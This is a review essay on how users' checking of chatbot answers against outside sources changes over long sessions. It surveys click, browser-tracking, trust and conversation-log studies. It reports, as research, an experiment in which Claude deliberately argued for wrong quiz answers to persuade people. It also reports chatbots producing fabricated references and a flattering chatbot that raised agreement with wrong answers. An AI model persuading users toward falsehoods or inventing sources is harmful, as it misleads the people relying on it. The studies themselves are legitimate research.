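# How users' reliance on external sources changes over long AI conversations

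## What counts as checking an AI's answer, and how often do people do it?

Many people now ask chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude questions they would once have typed into a search engine. *Beyond Search* (Gholami, Firullo and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that ChatGPT alone had roughly 700 million weekly users by mid-2025. Some chatbot answers contain false information, such as a wrong opening time or a reference to a study that doesn't exist. Researchers call these errors hallucinations, and readers often can't detect them from the wording alone because they are written as fluently as true statements.

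An *external source* is anything outside the conversation that can confirm or contradict an answer, such as a web page, a document, a person who knows the subject, or another tool. Consulting one to test an answer is an *external check*. Researchers have begun to ask whether people make fewer external checks as a conversation gets longer. Answering that requires knowing how often people check at the start, and in most of the settings where researchers have measured this, the rate is low.

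### A conversation of ten turns

An invented example shows what a user can do with an answer. Ana is planning four days in a city she has never visited, and she has a ten-turn conversation with a chatbot. A *turn* is one message from the user and the chatbot's reply. In turn 1 she asks which district to stay in and takes the suggestion. In turn 2 she asks whether the main museum opens on Mondays. The reply is yes, with a link to the museum's site, and she clicks the link and reads the opening hours. In turn 3 she asks about trains to the coast, then checks the times against the rail company's timetable in another tab. In turn 4 she learns that the trams take bank cards. In turn 5 she asks where that information comes from, and the reply repeats the claim in a longer paragraph.

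In turn 6 she asks for a hotel and clicks a link in the reply to book a room. The answer in turn 7, that the airport metro runs past midnight, is correct, but she doesn't believe it and pays for a taxi. In turns 8 and 9 she gets a packing list and an order for visiting the sights, and she copies both into her notes. In turn 10 she asks when the castle closes. The reply gives 10 p.m., and she plans her last night around that time, but the castle closes at 8 p.m.

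Ana made two external checks, on the museum and on the trains. Turn 5 was an *in-chat check*, because she asked the same chatbot what its answer was based on without leaving the conversation. It was also *scrutiny*, a visible message in the chat that asks for support or disputes an answer. Someone reading only the chat would see turn 5 but not the railway timetable. Her browser history would show the timetable and her clicks on two links from the chatbot, but it wouldn't be obvious that she clicked the museum link to test an answer and the hotel link to book a room. She accepted most of the chatbot's other answers without checking them.

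Both of her external checks came in the first three turns. She may have become less likely to check as the conversation went on, but her early questions were also the easiest to check, which could explain the pattern.

### Trust, reliance and why a questionnaire is not enough

*Trust* is a user's attitude towards the chatbot, and researchers usually measure it by questionnaire. *Reliance* is acting on the chatbot's answer, whatever the user's attitude. *Overreliance* is accepting a wrong answer, as Ana does when she plans her evening around the wrong closing time. *Underreliance* is rejecting a right one, as she does when she takes a taxi instead of following the metro answer. Checking is separate from all of these. Ana checked the museum's hours before relying on them, as users should, but she rejected the metro answer without checking anything.

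In their review of the research in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026) similarly separate skepticism (recognising that an answer may need a check), verification (making the check) and reliance (letting the answer affect a decision). They also distinguish attempted from successful verification, because a person can look something up and still miss the error. All 18 studies in their table examine reliance, but six examine verification and only two examine skepticism. Most of the evidence on checking in this literature is therefore inferred from people's final decisions. Blanchard and colleagues also describe the use of self-reports in place of measures of behaviour, and conclude that satisfaction and stated confidence are not good enough proxies for appropriate reliance.

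In several studies, people's attitudes towards a tool did not match how they used it or how well it worked for them. Visani Scozzi, Makri and Madhyastha (2026), in *Although Powerful, it's not Infallible*, watched 16 academic researchers use a chatbot for half an hour on a task from their own work. Nine said they did not trust such systems, but used them because they found them useful. In *ChatGPT vs. Google*, Xu, Feng and Chen (2023) randomly gave people either a ChatGPT-like tool or a Google-like one. The two groups reported similar trust, although the chatbot fell short on fact-checking tasks. By contrast, in *A New Era of Online Search*, an experiment with 1,526 Americans, participants said they preferred Google, even though ChatGPT users were faster and more often right. Researchers could not tell from any of these answers which claims a person had looked up.

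### Turns, tasks and months

"Longer" has several meanings here, and they are easy to confuse.

In one conversation, an academic in the study by Visani Scozzi and colleagues checked one of four quotations while summarising a paper with ChatGPT. She looked up the second quotation in the original because she knew from experience that quotations could be wrong. She found the words there and didn't check the next two. She hadn't checked the first either, so the successful check may not be why she skipped the last two.

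Length can also mean successive tasks within one *session*, a single sitting that may include one long conversation or several separate tasks. In *Blending Queries and Conversations*, Mayerhofer, Capra and Elsweiler (2025) gave people four health questions in a row, with a search engine and a chatbot side by side. One participant used both tools at first, then said they had come to like the chat and found its answers much more reliable, and got that task wrong.

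Over weeks or months, length means how long a person has been using chatbots. Gholami and colleagues followed a panel of American web users from 2019 to 2024 and found that people visited more distinct websites per week after they took up chatbots, and that the increase lasted. Visiting more websites doesn't necessarily mean checking more answers. Still, the result suggests that a finding from one time scale may not hold at another. A person could check less with every turn on a given evening and still read more of the web in October than in March.

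The amount of checking researchers record also depends on when they stop observing. Six of the 16 academics put off checking until they needed the information for a thesis, a protocol or a dataset. A researcher who stops recording when the chat ends will count those answers as unchecked and won't know whether they were checked later.

### How often people open the sources beside an answer

Many chatbots now attach links to their answers, so the easiest way to check an answer against an outside source is to click a link. In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, Ouyang and Narechania (2026) asked 12 undergraduates to put questions to nine systems, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Perplexity and DeepSeek. The questions covered sports, politics, geography, science and literature, such as why leaves change colour in the fall. The researchers told the students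 to study each answer and evaluate its accuracy, but gave no instructions about references. They recorded how often the students hovered over references and clicked them.

Hover and click rates both stayed below 25% on every system. ChatGPT had the highest engagement, at about 22% for hovers and 12% for clicks. Satisfaction ratings were mostly above 4 out of 5, even for systems whose references scored poorly for accuracy in the same paper.

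Being told to judge accuracy should have made the students check more than they usually do, though having no personal stake in autumn leaves could have made them check less. The study tracked cursor movements, so it missed any student who read a link's address without pointing at it or searched in another tab. The paper also doesn't define the denominator for its percentages. ChatGPT supplied 9.5 references per answer, so one click per answer would be a high rate if counted by answer and a low rate if counted by reference. With 12 students and systems from July 2025, the figures are only a rough indication that most references go unopened.

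Mayerhofer and colleagues could see more of what people were thinking because their 22 participants talked aloud as they worked on questions such as whether antioxidants help female subfertility. The participants were mostly well educated and recruited largely around the University of Regensburg. The chatbot ran on GPT-3.5, now an old model, and its answers neither named nor linked to sources. Key phrases in the answers were clickable, but clicking one only started a web search for it. The researchers coded four tactics they regarded as verification across 88 task attempts (22 people, four tasks each).

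| Tools the participant used | Attempts | Judged a source by its origin | Weighed sources against each other | Looked for agreement between sources | Compared with own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web search only | 26 | 16 | 0 | 5 | 7 |
| Chat only | 17 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Both | 45 | 27 | 7 | 14 | 15 |

The chat-only row is nearly empty, partly because any participant who left the chat to look something up was counted in the "both" row. The study's design also contributed, because nobody can judge where an answer came from if the answer doesn't show it. The table overstates outside checking in the other rows because they include people comparing an answer with their own knowledge, which isn't an external check in the sense used here.

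Participants could have asked the chatbot for sources. According to the paper, none did, but it also describes one who asked which studies say that antioxidants help with subfertility. That question should count as an in-chat check, and it is the only entry in the chat-only row. The participant ended up with the right answer. Another participant noticed that the chat gave no source and found this a little bothersome, but then said they trusted it completely.

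Two people used at least one of the four tactics on every task, and five never used any of them. People who switched from the chat to the search engine mostly wanted to verify an answer, while those who switched from the search engine to the chat were usually frustrated with their search results.

There was almost no correlation (0.03) between using at least one checking tactic and ending with the right answer. This doesn't show that checking is useless, because participants used both tools most on the two questions they found hardest. The most common tactic was also just a glance at where a page came from, which doesn't test the claim.

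The academics whom Visani Scozzi and colleagues observed did ask for sources, and several left the chat for Google Scholar or a digital library. One went back to the chatbot three times for references. Its replies included fabricated references in a convincing academic format and repeated the same two links, so a check within the chat can fail for the same reason the original answer did. The academics were working on their own research and had professional reasons to care about sources. Visani Scozzi and colleagues don't report a rate that can be compared with the students' 12%.

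### Clicks beside AI summaries in search

Much larger records exist for Google's AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries that appear above many search results. Getting one of these summaries resembles the first turn of a conversation, since the user asks a question and receives a prose answer with a few links. In a February 2026 Pew Research Center survey, 60% of American adults said they read such summaries.

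People rarely open the links in Google's AI summaries, according to Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025), which covers 68,879 distinct Google searches by 900 American adults in March 2025. About 18% of the searches produced an AI summary. On pages with a summary, people clicked a link inside it on 1% of visits and an ordinary search result on 8%. On pages without one, they clicked a result on 15% of visits. They ended their browsing session after 26% of visits to pages with a summary, compared with 16% for pages without.

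Pew counts a click only when the next page a person visited matched a link on the results page, and for the summary only the first three cited links qualify. Pew also had to rerun the searches in April to find out which ones produced a summary, so it did not record exactly what each person saw. Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the same data in *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* and found that the gaps persisted after they allowed for the wording of the query and each person's habits, though they make no causal claim.

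*Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic* (Agarwal and Sen, 2026) reports an experiment testing whether Google's AI summaries reduce clicks to outside sites. In January and February 2026, 1,065 people in the United States installed a browser extension for two weeks. For a randomly chosen group, the extension silently removed the summaries and moved the other results up. On searches that would trigger a summary, people who saw it made 0.38 clicks to outside sites per search, compared with 0.61 for people who didn't. The share of these searches with no outside click was 72% with the summary and 54% without. The two groups behaved alike on searches that triggered no summary, as expected if the summary caused the difference. The effect appeared only when the summary was at the top of the page. The paper is a preliminary draft.

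By these figures, 28% of searches with a summary led to at least one outside click, about three times Pew's combined 9% (8% plus 1%). Differences in method probably explain a good part of the gap. Agarwal and Sen logged clicks directly, on desktop computers, among fairly active users who take paid surveys, while Pew inferred clicks from the next page visited in a broader sample.

On a page of plain links, people click to get an answer. When a summary has already given one, they may click to check it, or just to reach a shop or a longer article. So neither study shows that summaries cut *checking* by a third or a half. Pew's 1% figure for clicks on cited sources comes closest to a rate of checking, but it could include people who only wanted to read more.

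### Sites visited with a chatbot and with a search engine

The evidence on site visits is weaker for chatbots. Agarwal and Sen sent a third group to Google's AI Mode, a conversational interface, and those who kept using it clicked through to publishers much less than the control group. But many participants dropped out or installed tools to get around it, and Agarwal and Sen treat the result as exploratory.

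Gholami and colleagues analyzed browser records from 308 American Chrome users, who chose which tools to use. They define a session as browsing with no gap longer than 30 minutes. Among chatbot users, sessions included an average of about 6 different sites when they used a chatbot but no search engine, about 17 when they used a search engine but no chatbot, and about 21 when they used both.

Comparing the 6 sites visited in chatbot-only sessions with the 17 in search-only sessions is a poor way to measure how much people look around. Anyone who checks a chatbot's answer on Google is counted in the group that used both tools, which averaged 21. People also use the two tools for different tasks, and search-only sessions had a median length of almost two hours, long enough to include plenty of browsing unrelated to the search. Sessions with neither tool averaged about 6 sites, roughly the same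 as chatbot-only sessions. Chatbot-only sessions were also rare, since even among chatbot users, only about 8% of sessions included a chatbot at all.

The number of sites a person opens is a loose measure of checking unless it is tied to a particular question and answer. The browser-tracking experiment in *The Decision to Verify* (2026) does this by counting the messages each participant sent to the chatbot and the web addresses they opened, separating ordinary websites from other AI tools.

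## Do people check less as a session goes on?

*The Decision to Verify* reports the most direct test so far, which found no clear decline. Participants were about as likely to open an outside website late in a series of six questions as early on. Other researchers saw people grow less careful during a long session, but those people were mostly checking results inside the tool, and the researchers didn't count the checks. In another experiment, people became harder to mislead with each question. These findings conflict less than they seem to, because the researchers looked at different things: visits to web pages, inspection of a tool's output, acceptance of its answers, and trust.

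### Visits to outside websites

*The Decision to Verify* analysed data from 199 adults on Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Each participant answered six multiple-choice questions in random order. Every question page included a chatbot, built on OpenAI's GPT-4.1, with its answer already showing. The chatbot gave wrong answers to three of the six questions, chosen at random, and right answers to the other three. One question asked which country has the most forest per person. The right answer at the time was Suriname, and the chatbot's wrong answer was French Guiana, a French territory.

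Participants could reply to the chatbot, press a button that opened a Google search for the question, or go to any other website or AI tool. A browser extension logged the address of each tab they used.

Randomizing the order solves a problem with Ana's invented conversation, where the early questions were also the easiest to check. With a random order, easy and hard questions turn up about equally often at the start and at the end, so a consistent change in checking would have to come from people's progress through the session.

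For each question, the researchers recorded whether the participant had opened at least one outside page, and they estimated how the odds of doing so changed with the question's place in the order. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. The estimates are on a logarithmic scale, where zero means that order makes no difference and a positive number means more checking later on. The estimate was 0.07 for ordinary websites and 0.04 for other AI tools, such as a second chatbot or Google's AI summaries. If order had no effect, estimates at least this far from zero would turn up by chance 56% and 76% of the time, respectively.

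A participant with a 50% chance of opening a website on the first question would have an estimated chance of about 55% on the sixth, with a margin of error from roughly 38% to 71%. These figures assume that the researchers rescaled question order along with their other continuous variables, as their description suggests. A large drop in outside checking over six questions therefore looks unlikely, but the study could have missed a moderate decline.

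Most participants either always checked or never did. Of the 199, 82 opened an ordinary website on all six questions and 63 never opened one. The estimate of the order effect depends largely on the other 54, who opened one on only some questions. Mayerhofer and colleagues' much smaller study also had participants of both kinds. People who arrive with a firm habit of checking or not checking may not change it over six short questions.

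The yes-or-no measure also doesn't show changes in how thoroughly people check. A participant who read five pages on the first question and glanced at one on the last counts as having checked both times. The extension logged the tab that the search button opened, so looking at a list of search results seems to count as a visit too. The median participant opened only one ordinary page per question.

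Even so, about 55% of participants opened an ordinary website on any given question, far more than the click rates on chatbot references in the previous section would suggest. The search button, which sat right below the chatbot and which the researchers meant to encourage checking, probably explains part of the difference. The participants were also unusual, because most people who started the survey left when they learned they had to install the extension. Some who stayed may have worked in a separate browser window to avoid being tracked.

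Only 1% of the ordinary pages that participants opened came from links the chatbot had supplied, so a study that counted only clicks on those links would have missed nearly all of their outside checking.

People were about as likely to open a website when the chatbot's answer was wrong as when it was right (an estimate of 0.02, p = .92). Whether the first answer they saw was right also made no clear difference. They were more likely to open a website when they thought the question was hard for a chatbot, but they rated this difficulty after answering, so the search results could already have influenced the rating.

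Participants described themselves as more selective than they appeared in the logs. When asked how they decided whether to trust the chatbot, 115 described checking under certain conditions, such as when an answer sounded wrong. Another 33 said they always checked, and 51 didn't mention checking. In the logs, far fewer than 115 switched between opening and not opening websites, though the two counts don't measure exactly the same thing, since people could also check with another AI tool.

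### Checks inside the tool

In the same experiment, people did write to the chatbot less as they went on (estimate for sending any message -0.44, p < .001). On the scale used above, a participant with an even chance of writing to the chatbot on the first question would have about a 22% chance on the sixth. On any given question, more than three quarters of participants sent nothing. The researchers suspect that people were tired of the survey.

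The analysis counts those messages without sorting them by purpose, so some may have been in-chat checks and others ordinary follow-up questions. The browser logs showed no fall in visits to other sites to match the one in the chats, which by itself would suggest that people lost interest.

*How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System* (He, Kim and colleagues, 2026) contains the clearest report of a decline in checking itself. Its 13 participants used a system that breaks a task into steps and gives each step to an *AI agent*, a program that uses a language model to do one kind of work, such as searching the web or doing arithmetic. The system displays the plan as a diagram that the user can edit. One task was to find the average number of chapters in the *Harry Potter* books, and another was to find the distance between the birthplaces of two basketball players. The plans could contain errors,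 and participants had to correct them and produce the right answer.

Each person did eight tasks, four with the full system and four with a simpler version, in visits lasting 70 to 171 minutes. Early on, participants often checked intermediate results by redoing calculations or by reading what the agents had produced and how. In the second half they checked less, and they accepted plausible results without reviewing everything those results depended on. He et al. attributed this to fatigue and a rush to finish.

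The evidence for the decline comes from researchers watching people work. They recorded the screens but don't report how many checks people made on each task or how many of the 13 participants became less careful. They also use "session" for each block of four tasks, so it isn't clear whether checking fell in the second half of each block or in the second half of the whole visit.

The choice of tool is unlikely to explain the pattern, because seven participants began with the full system and six with the simpler one, and the researchers randomised the order of the questions. The sample is a bigger problem, since all 13 people worked at one industrial research lab and nine said they used language models constantly. On average, the participants rated their understanding of the models' limitations at 5.62 out of 7 and their habit of verifying answers at 5.31. If the observation is right, people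 who know that these systems make mistakes can still become less careful, but a study of 13 colleagues can't show how common this is.

Most of what these participants did was not external checking. Reading an agent's log, even one that lists search results, is closer to asking a chatbot what its answer is based on than to opening the original page. Redoing a sum with a separate calculator would count as an external check, but the paper doesn't describe how people did their sums.

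Both findings could be correct. The quiz survey took about 20 minutes on average, while the planning visits lasted more than an hour and involved much more work. He and colleagues also describe checks becoming *lighter*, and a log that records only whether someone opened a page wouldn't show that. People may also have learned which steps tended to fail and concentrated on checking those, so fewer checks wouldn't necessarily mean worse checking.

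### Accepting wrong answers

A session can also change how readily people accept what a chatbot tells them, whether or not they look anything up. Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, tested this with a ten-question quiz. 180 people took the quiz alone. The rest had a chat partner who tried, on each question, to talk them into one of two possible answers. The partner was another person for 354 quiz takers and the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet for another 354. Quiz takers earned money for correct answers, and human persuaders earned money for persuading them.

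The researchers randomly assigned the partner to argue for the right or wrong answer on each question. The quiz takers knew that their partner could be a person or an AI and that its input might not be helpful. The rules forbade web searches and other AI tools, so anyone who checked an outside source would have broken them. The researchers measured *compliance*, the share of questions on which people chose the answer their partner had argued for.

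Quiz takers chose the wrong answer 46% of the time when Claude argued for it and 35% of the time when a person did, but this gap shrank as the quiz went on. Compliance with Claude's wrong answers fell by 1.58% per question, or about 14 percentage points from the first question to the tenth if the decline was steady. When Claude argued for the right answer, compliance fell by only 0.45% per question, which could be due to chance. Compliance with human persuaders did not fall in either case.

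A follow-up experiment with another model, DeepSeek v3, produced a similar pattern, with a fall of 1.29% per question for wrong answers. The pattern therefore doesn't depend on a single model, although both experiments used the same kind of quiz.

Quiz takers seem to have become more wary after noticing that Claude was wrong. Liu and colleagues looked at cases where someone stayed at least 80% confident in the right answer while Claude argued for the wrong one. Overall compliance was 72.6% before such an experience and 60.5% after it. With human persuaders, compliance hardly changed. The analysis was exploratory, and people who are confident in right answers may be harder to persuade anyway, so the experience may not explain the whole drop.

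An ordinary chatbot would give its users fewer chances to learn this. Claude deliberately argued for the wrong answer on about half the questions. Occasional honest mistakes can go unnoticed, and each right answer in between gives people a reason to be less careful. The experiment shows that people can become more resistant to being misled during a session when errors are frequent and some are easy to spot. People still did worse with a deceptive partner, getting 55% of those questions right, compared with 70% for people working alone.

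The chatbot in *The Decision to Verify* was also wrong half the time, but people in that study were free to search. Later in the quiz, they were slightly less likely to agree with the chatbot's wrong answers and slightly more likely to find the right one. Both changes are in the same direction as Liu and colleagues' result, but neither is statistically significant (p = .14 and p = .08).

The chatbot's tone affected agreement more clearly than question order did. The study compared a neutral chatbot with a warm one, which opened with "Amazing question!", added emojis and offered to keep talking. Participants with the warm version agreed more often with wrong answers (0.72, p = .03). They were no less likely to open a website, so the warm tone doesn't seem to have worked by discouraging checks. It also had no clear effect on accuracy. With four options per question, someone who rejected the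 chatbot's wrong answer could still pick another wrong one, so agreement could change without accuracy changing. The effect on agreement is one of many the researchers tested and would need to be replicated before anyone relied on it.

Opening more ordinary websites did not make participants more accurate either (-0.03, p = .66). This is weaker evidence against checking than it seems, because the researchers used the most common misleading answer in the search results as the chatbot's wrong answer. A quick search was therefore likely to support the mistake. On a question about plant biodiversity in South America, even a Wikipedia article ranked Venezuela, the chatbot's wrong answer, above Colombia, the right one.

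People who visited more AI tools were more accurate overall, but they did no better on the questions where they visited more tools than usual. People who consult a second chatbot may simply be better at this kind of quiz. Participants' answers were slightly better when they sent the original chatbot more messages than usual (0.15, p = .04). Whether the chatbot's own answer was right made a much larger difference. When it was right, a participant's odds of being right were about eight times as high as when it was wrong.

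### Trust during a session

He and colleagues describe a "trust-fatigue paradox", in which trust rose while checking fell. Their evidence for the rise in trust is an increase from 3.62 to 5.54 on a seven-point scale, but the two scores come from different questions. Before the tasks, participants rated whether they trusted information from language models to be accurate. Afterwards, they rated whether they trusted the system's automatic tools for merging and splitting steps to make appropriate changes. Someone could doubt a model's facts but trust it to merge two steps in a diagram, so the scores could differ even if that person's trust hadn't changed.

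The study also can't show that anyone's trust rose from the beginning of the visit to the end, because of when the ratings were collected. Participants filled in a questionnaire after each block of four tasks, so the seven who used the full system first gave the second rating halfway through their visit.

In *Authorship Drift*, Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026) tracked trust much more closely. They gave 302 people up to 30 minutes to write an argumentative essay with help from GPT-4.1. Before sending each new message, participants rated how much they trusted the model to support them in the task and how confident they were that they could finish it on their own (their *self-efficacy*).

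On average, trust rose by 0.11 points per turn on a seven-point scale, and self-efficacy fell by about the same amount. Participants took 4.67 turns on average, so the typical change over an essay was about half a point. Trust was stable for 76.5% of participants, meaning they finished within a point of where they started and never moved two points away. Another 15.6% ended at least two points higher. They started at 4.0 on average, compared with almost 6 for the stable group, so much of the rise may have come from doubtful users moving towards the level where others started. Trust fell by two points or more for only three people.

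Participants' self-efficacy, or confidence in their own ability, changed more than their trust in the model. It fell by at least two points for 27.5% of participants, who used more of their messages to ask the model to edit their text than participants with stable self-efficacy did. Those with stable self-efficacy also had less of the model's text in their final essays. People who trusted the model more tended to lose less self-efficacy, so trust in the model didn't simply replace confidence in themselves.

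None of this shows whether the writers checked anything, because Park and colleagues did not record whether anyone looked up the information the model supplied. About 16% of the writers' messages asked for information, including evidence such as scientific studies to support an argument. Participants whose trust rose made more of these requests than those whose trust was stable. The messages labelled "reviewing" asked for feedback on the user's own draft, so they weren't checks on the model. The constant ratings may have changed people's behaviour slightly, since 19% said the ratings distracted them or made them think more about their choices.

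If trust rises during a session and trusting people check less, outside checking should fall. *The Decision to Verify* provides some evidence that trusting people check less. Participants who trusted chatbots more were much less likely to open ordinary websites (-2.72, p < .001) and less likely to visit other AI tools (-1.18, p = .003), but more likely to write to the chatbot they were using (0.99, p = .03). Some of them may have been asking the chatbot to check itself.

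These estimates compare trusting people with doubtful ones, however, so they don't show how one person's checking changes when their trust rises by half a point. The researchers also measured trust after the quiz. By then, anyone who had looked up the answers could have found that the chatbot was often wrong, so checking may have lowered trust, in addition to any effect of trust on checking.

Participants who trusted the chatbot did better when its answer was correct and worse when it was wrong, so trust had little overall effect on accuracy across the six questions. Participants who were more familiar with terms such as "hallucination" and "large language model" were better at finding the right answer when the chatbot was wrong. They were not clearly more likely to open outside pages, so they may have been better at judging what they found.

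### A series of tasks and one long conversation

In most of these studies, a longer session meant more separate tasks. The six quiz questions in *The Decision to Verify* each had their own page and chatbot window, and participants sent an average of one message for every three questions. Many never had a conversation with the chatbot. Liu and colleagues' quiz takers had ten short chats of about two turns each. These designs show what happens after someone has used a chatbot for several questions in a row, but they provide little evidence about turn 30 of a discussion in which later answers build on earlier ones.

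The essay study came closer, because each participant worked on one piece of writing in a continuous exchange. But participants chose how many turns to take, and the number ranged from 1 to 25. People who found the model useful may have kept going while others stopped, so the long conversations may have come from people who were already more inclined to trust it.

None of the four studies assigned some people to a long conversation and others to a short one, so it's hard to separate the effect of length from the effects of tiredness, practice or the kind of person who keeps chatting. The table lists what each study measured as sessions went on. Only the first two rows cover checking against external sources.

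| Study | Time scale | Measure | Direction as the session went on |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The Decision to Verify* | Six questions, about 20 minutes | Opening any ordinary website | No clear change |
| *The Decision to Verify* | Six questions, about 20 minutes | Opening any other AI tool | No clear change |
| *The Decision to Verify* | Six questions, about 20 minutes | Sending the chatbot any message | Down |
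| He and colleagues | Eight tasks, 70–171 minutes | Checks seen by the researchers, mostly inside the tool | Down, but without counts |
| Liu and colleagues | Ten questions | Accepting wrong answers that Claude argued for | Down |
| Liu and colleagues | Ten questions | Accepting right answers that Claude argued for | No clear change |
| Park and colleagues | One essay, 4.67 turns on average | Trust in the model | Up slightly |
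| Park and colleagues | One essay, 4.67 turns on average | Confidence in finishing the task alone | Down slightly |

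## What do records of real conversations show about long ones?

*Signals, Evidence, and Context* (Biswas and Lin, 2026) analyzed 98,007 real conversations and found that users questioned the chatbot about as often late in a conversation as early on. Biswas and Lin had only the text of the chats, so they could count how often users scrutinized the chatbot but not how often they checked external sources.

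The conversations come from two public collections. ShareChat holds chats that users of ChatGPT, Gemini and other chatbots chose to publish through a share link. Yan, Nguyen and colleagues (*ShareChat*, 2025) found these links by searching the Internet Archive, a library of saved web pages. WildChat holds chats between OpenAI's models and people who got free access in exchange for letting researchers keep the logs. Neither collection is a representative sample of users. People may share a chat because it went unusually well or badly, and WildChat's users knew that researchers would keep what they wrote.

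### How a model labelled the replies

Biswas and Lin paired each chatbot answer with the user's next message, which gave them 489,283 pairs. A language model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, then read each pair along with some of the earlier conversation and gave the user's message one of four labels:

- *Checking* means asking for a source, for the grounds of a claim or for confirmation, as in "Are you sure?" This is an in-chat check.
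- *Challenging* means saying that the answer is wrong or proposing a different one. A message that both checks and challenges counts as challenging.
- *Accepting* means carrying on without doing either.
- *Not qualifying* means that the message doesn't respond to a claim or recommendation that anyone could check.

Without the last group, there were 368,644 replies. Of these, 28.7% were either checking or challenging, which Biswas and Lin together call scrutiny. The scrutiny rate was 30.3% in ShareChat and 25.2% in WildChat.

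One human coder reviewed 650 of these messages without seeing the model's labels, and agreed with 92% of the challenging labels, 89% of the checking and 81% of the accepting. No second person coded the same messages, so how often two people would agree is unknown. The audit also can't show how much scrutiny the model missed, though the lower agreement on accepting labels suggests that it missed some. If every reply wrongly labelled accepting was scrutiny, the true rate of scrutiny would be about 40%.

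Labelling errors would distort a trend only if they became more or less common as conversations went on. That could happen here, because the labelling model was given at most 2,500 characters of the earlier conversation, and a late dispute can refer to something the chatbot wrote much earlier.

### What "accepting" covers

Ana, the traveller in the invented example, checked her train times against a timetable and right afterwards asked the chatbot about trams. A labeller would probably call that message accepting. If the timetable had contradicted the chatbot, she might have written back to say so, and her message would have been a challenge. Outside checks that confirm an answer therefore tend not to appear in a transcript, while those that contradict it sometimes appear as disputes.

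The last answer she received, about the castle's closing time, wouldn't be in the data, because Biswas and Lin paired each answer with the user's reply and she didn't write one. The same is true of the final answer in every conversation, including any that sent the user straight to a search engine. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of conversations with Claude, notes a related gap, because someone may act on a chatbot's guidance, regret it, and never return to the conversation to say so.

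How much users question a chatbot in their messages can't be used to measure how much they check its answers elsewhere, since messages and logged page visits changed differently in *The Decision to Verify*. It is also a poor guide to whether users are catching errors. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (Huang, 2026) used WildChat to examine what people wrote after the chatbot had clearly agreed or disagreed with one of their views. Among those who replied, 20.5% pushed back after a disagreement and 8.2% after an agreement. Whether the chatbot was right made less difference. After a disagreement, users pushed back 23.8% of the time when a language model judged the chatbot's position incorrect and 19.3% when it judged the position correct.

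Nobody randomised when the chatbot agreed or disagreed, so other differences between the conversations may explain part of the gap. But if a chatbot agreed with its user more as a conversation went on, scrutiny could fall without the user becoming less careful.

### Few saved answers contain a link

Users in these records often saw claims of authority without a link, at least in the saved text. Biswas and Lin found language such as "research suggests" in 31.9% of the answers that preceded the qualifying replies, and an explicit web address in 1.33%. The 31.9% figure is probably too high. A person reviewed about 20 answers that the word-matching program had flagged for such language, and only about two thirds contained it, which would lower the share to about 21%.

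Saved chats lose many of the links that were on the screen, so the 1.33% doesn't measure how often people saw a link. ShareChat keeps separate source lists for Perplexity and Grok but not for ChatGPT or Gemini. Even for Perplexity, a search tool built around citations, 39.8% of the answers worded as if they cited something had no saved source. By contrast, Ouyang and Narechania found many references when they ran ChatGPT themselves.

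When an answer contained a web address, the odds that the user would check the answer rather than accept it were 73% higher, and the odds that the user would challenge it rather than accept it were 86% higher. The links didn't necessarily make people suspicious. A chatbot may supply a link because the user has already asked for a source or because the subject is disputed.

### Scrutiny by position in the conversation

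Of the 98,007 conversations, 18,847 had at least five qualifying replies. For these, Biswas and Lin calculated the share of scrutiny at each stage of the conversation. They scaled every conversation to the same length, so the middle of a five-reply chat lines up with the middle of a fifty-reply one. They describe the share as "relatively flat" across the conversation but give no figures, so the size of any small rise or fall is unknown.

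Another of their results makes a steep change less likely. They tested how well a statistical model could predict whether a user would accept, check or challenge the AI's answer. A model given the opening topic, the kind of request and the turn number scored only 0.592, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. If scrutiny fell sharply as turns went by, including the turn number would probably have produced a higher score.

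Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, seem at first to have found an increase in scrutiny rather than a decline. They read about a hundred conversations and marked by hand every user message that gave feedback on the previous answer. This category is much broader than scrutiny, since it includes praise, rephrased requests and requests for missing information. The conversations came from WildChat and from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a million chats from a site where people try out and compare models.

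| Source of the conversations | Second message contained feedback | Fifth or later message contained feedback |
|---|---|---|
| LMSYS-Chat-1M | 43 of 74 (58%) | 24 of 25 (96%) |
| WildChat | 30 of 34 (88%) | 85 of 86 (99%) |

In the LMSYS chats, feedback became much more common as conversations went on. But 74 people wrote a second message and only 32 wrote a third, so the later figures cover only those who continued, and they may have continued because they hadn't got what they wanted.

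### Why the people who stay can create a false trend

When some users stop earlier than others, average behaviour can change over the course of a conversation even if no individual's behaviour does. Suppose that in 50 of 100 conversations, sceptical users check 40% of answers and stop after 2 turns. In the other 50, trusting users check 10% of answers and continue for 10 turns.

In each of the first two turns, the sceptical users check 20 of their 50 answers and the trusting users check 5 of their 50, so the pooled rate is 25%. From turn 3 only the trusting users remain. They still check 5 of their 50 answers, so the pooled rate falls to 10% although nobody changed their behaviour. Someone who saw only the pooled rate would conclude that people become careless after two turns.

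Averaging across sessions of different lengths has misled people who study online behaviour. Lerman (2017), in *Computational Social Scientist Beware*, describes a study of Facebook in which users seemed to spend more time on each post as a session went on. Among sessions of the same length, time per post fell instead. The overall average rose because people with long sessions read more slowly throughout, and the faster readers left earlier.

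Lerman recommends comparing sessions of equal length and shuffling the order of events within each session. Shuffling removes any real change over time, so a trend that remains in the pooled data must come from the mix of people. In the example above, the fall from 25% to 10% would remain because each user checks at the same rate throughout.

The bias can also be in the opposite direction. A user who rejects an answer often has to write again to get a better one, so disputes can make a conversation longer. If the sceptical users in the example stayed for 10 turns and the trusting ones left after 2, the pooled rate would rise from 25% to 40%, again without any user changing their behaviour.

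There is some evidence for both patterns. Huang found that WildChat users were slightly more likely to leave after the chatbot disagreed with them, so some of the people with the most reason to argue would be missing from long conversations. *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2024) found that LMSYS conversations containing feedback averaged 5.5 turns, compared with 2 for the whole collection. Disputes may have lengthened those conversations, but longer conversations also have more chances to contain feedback, and single-turn ones can't contain any.

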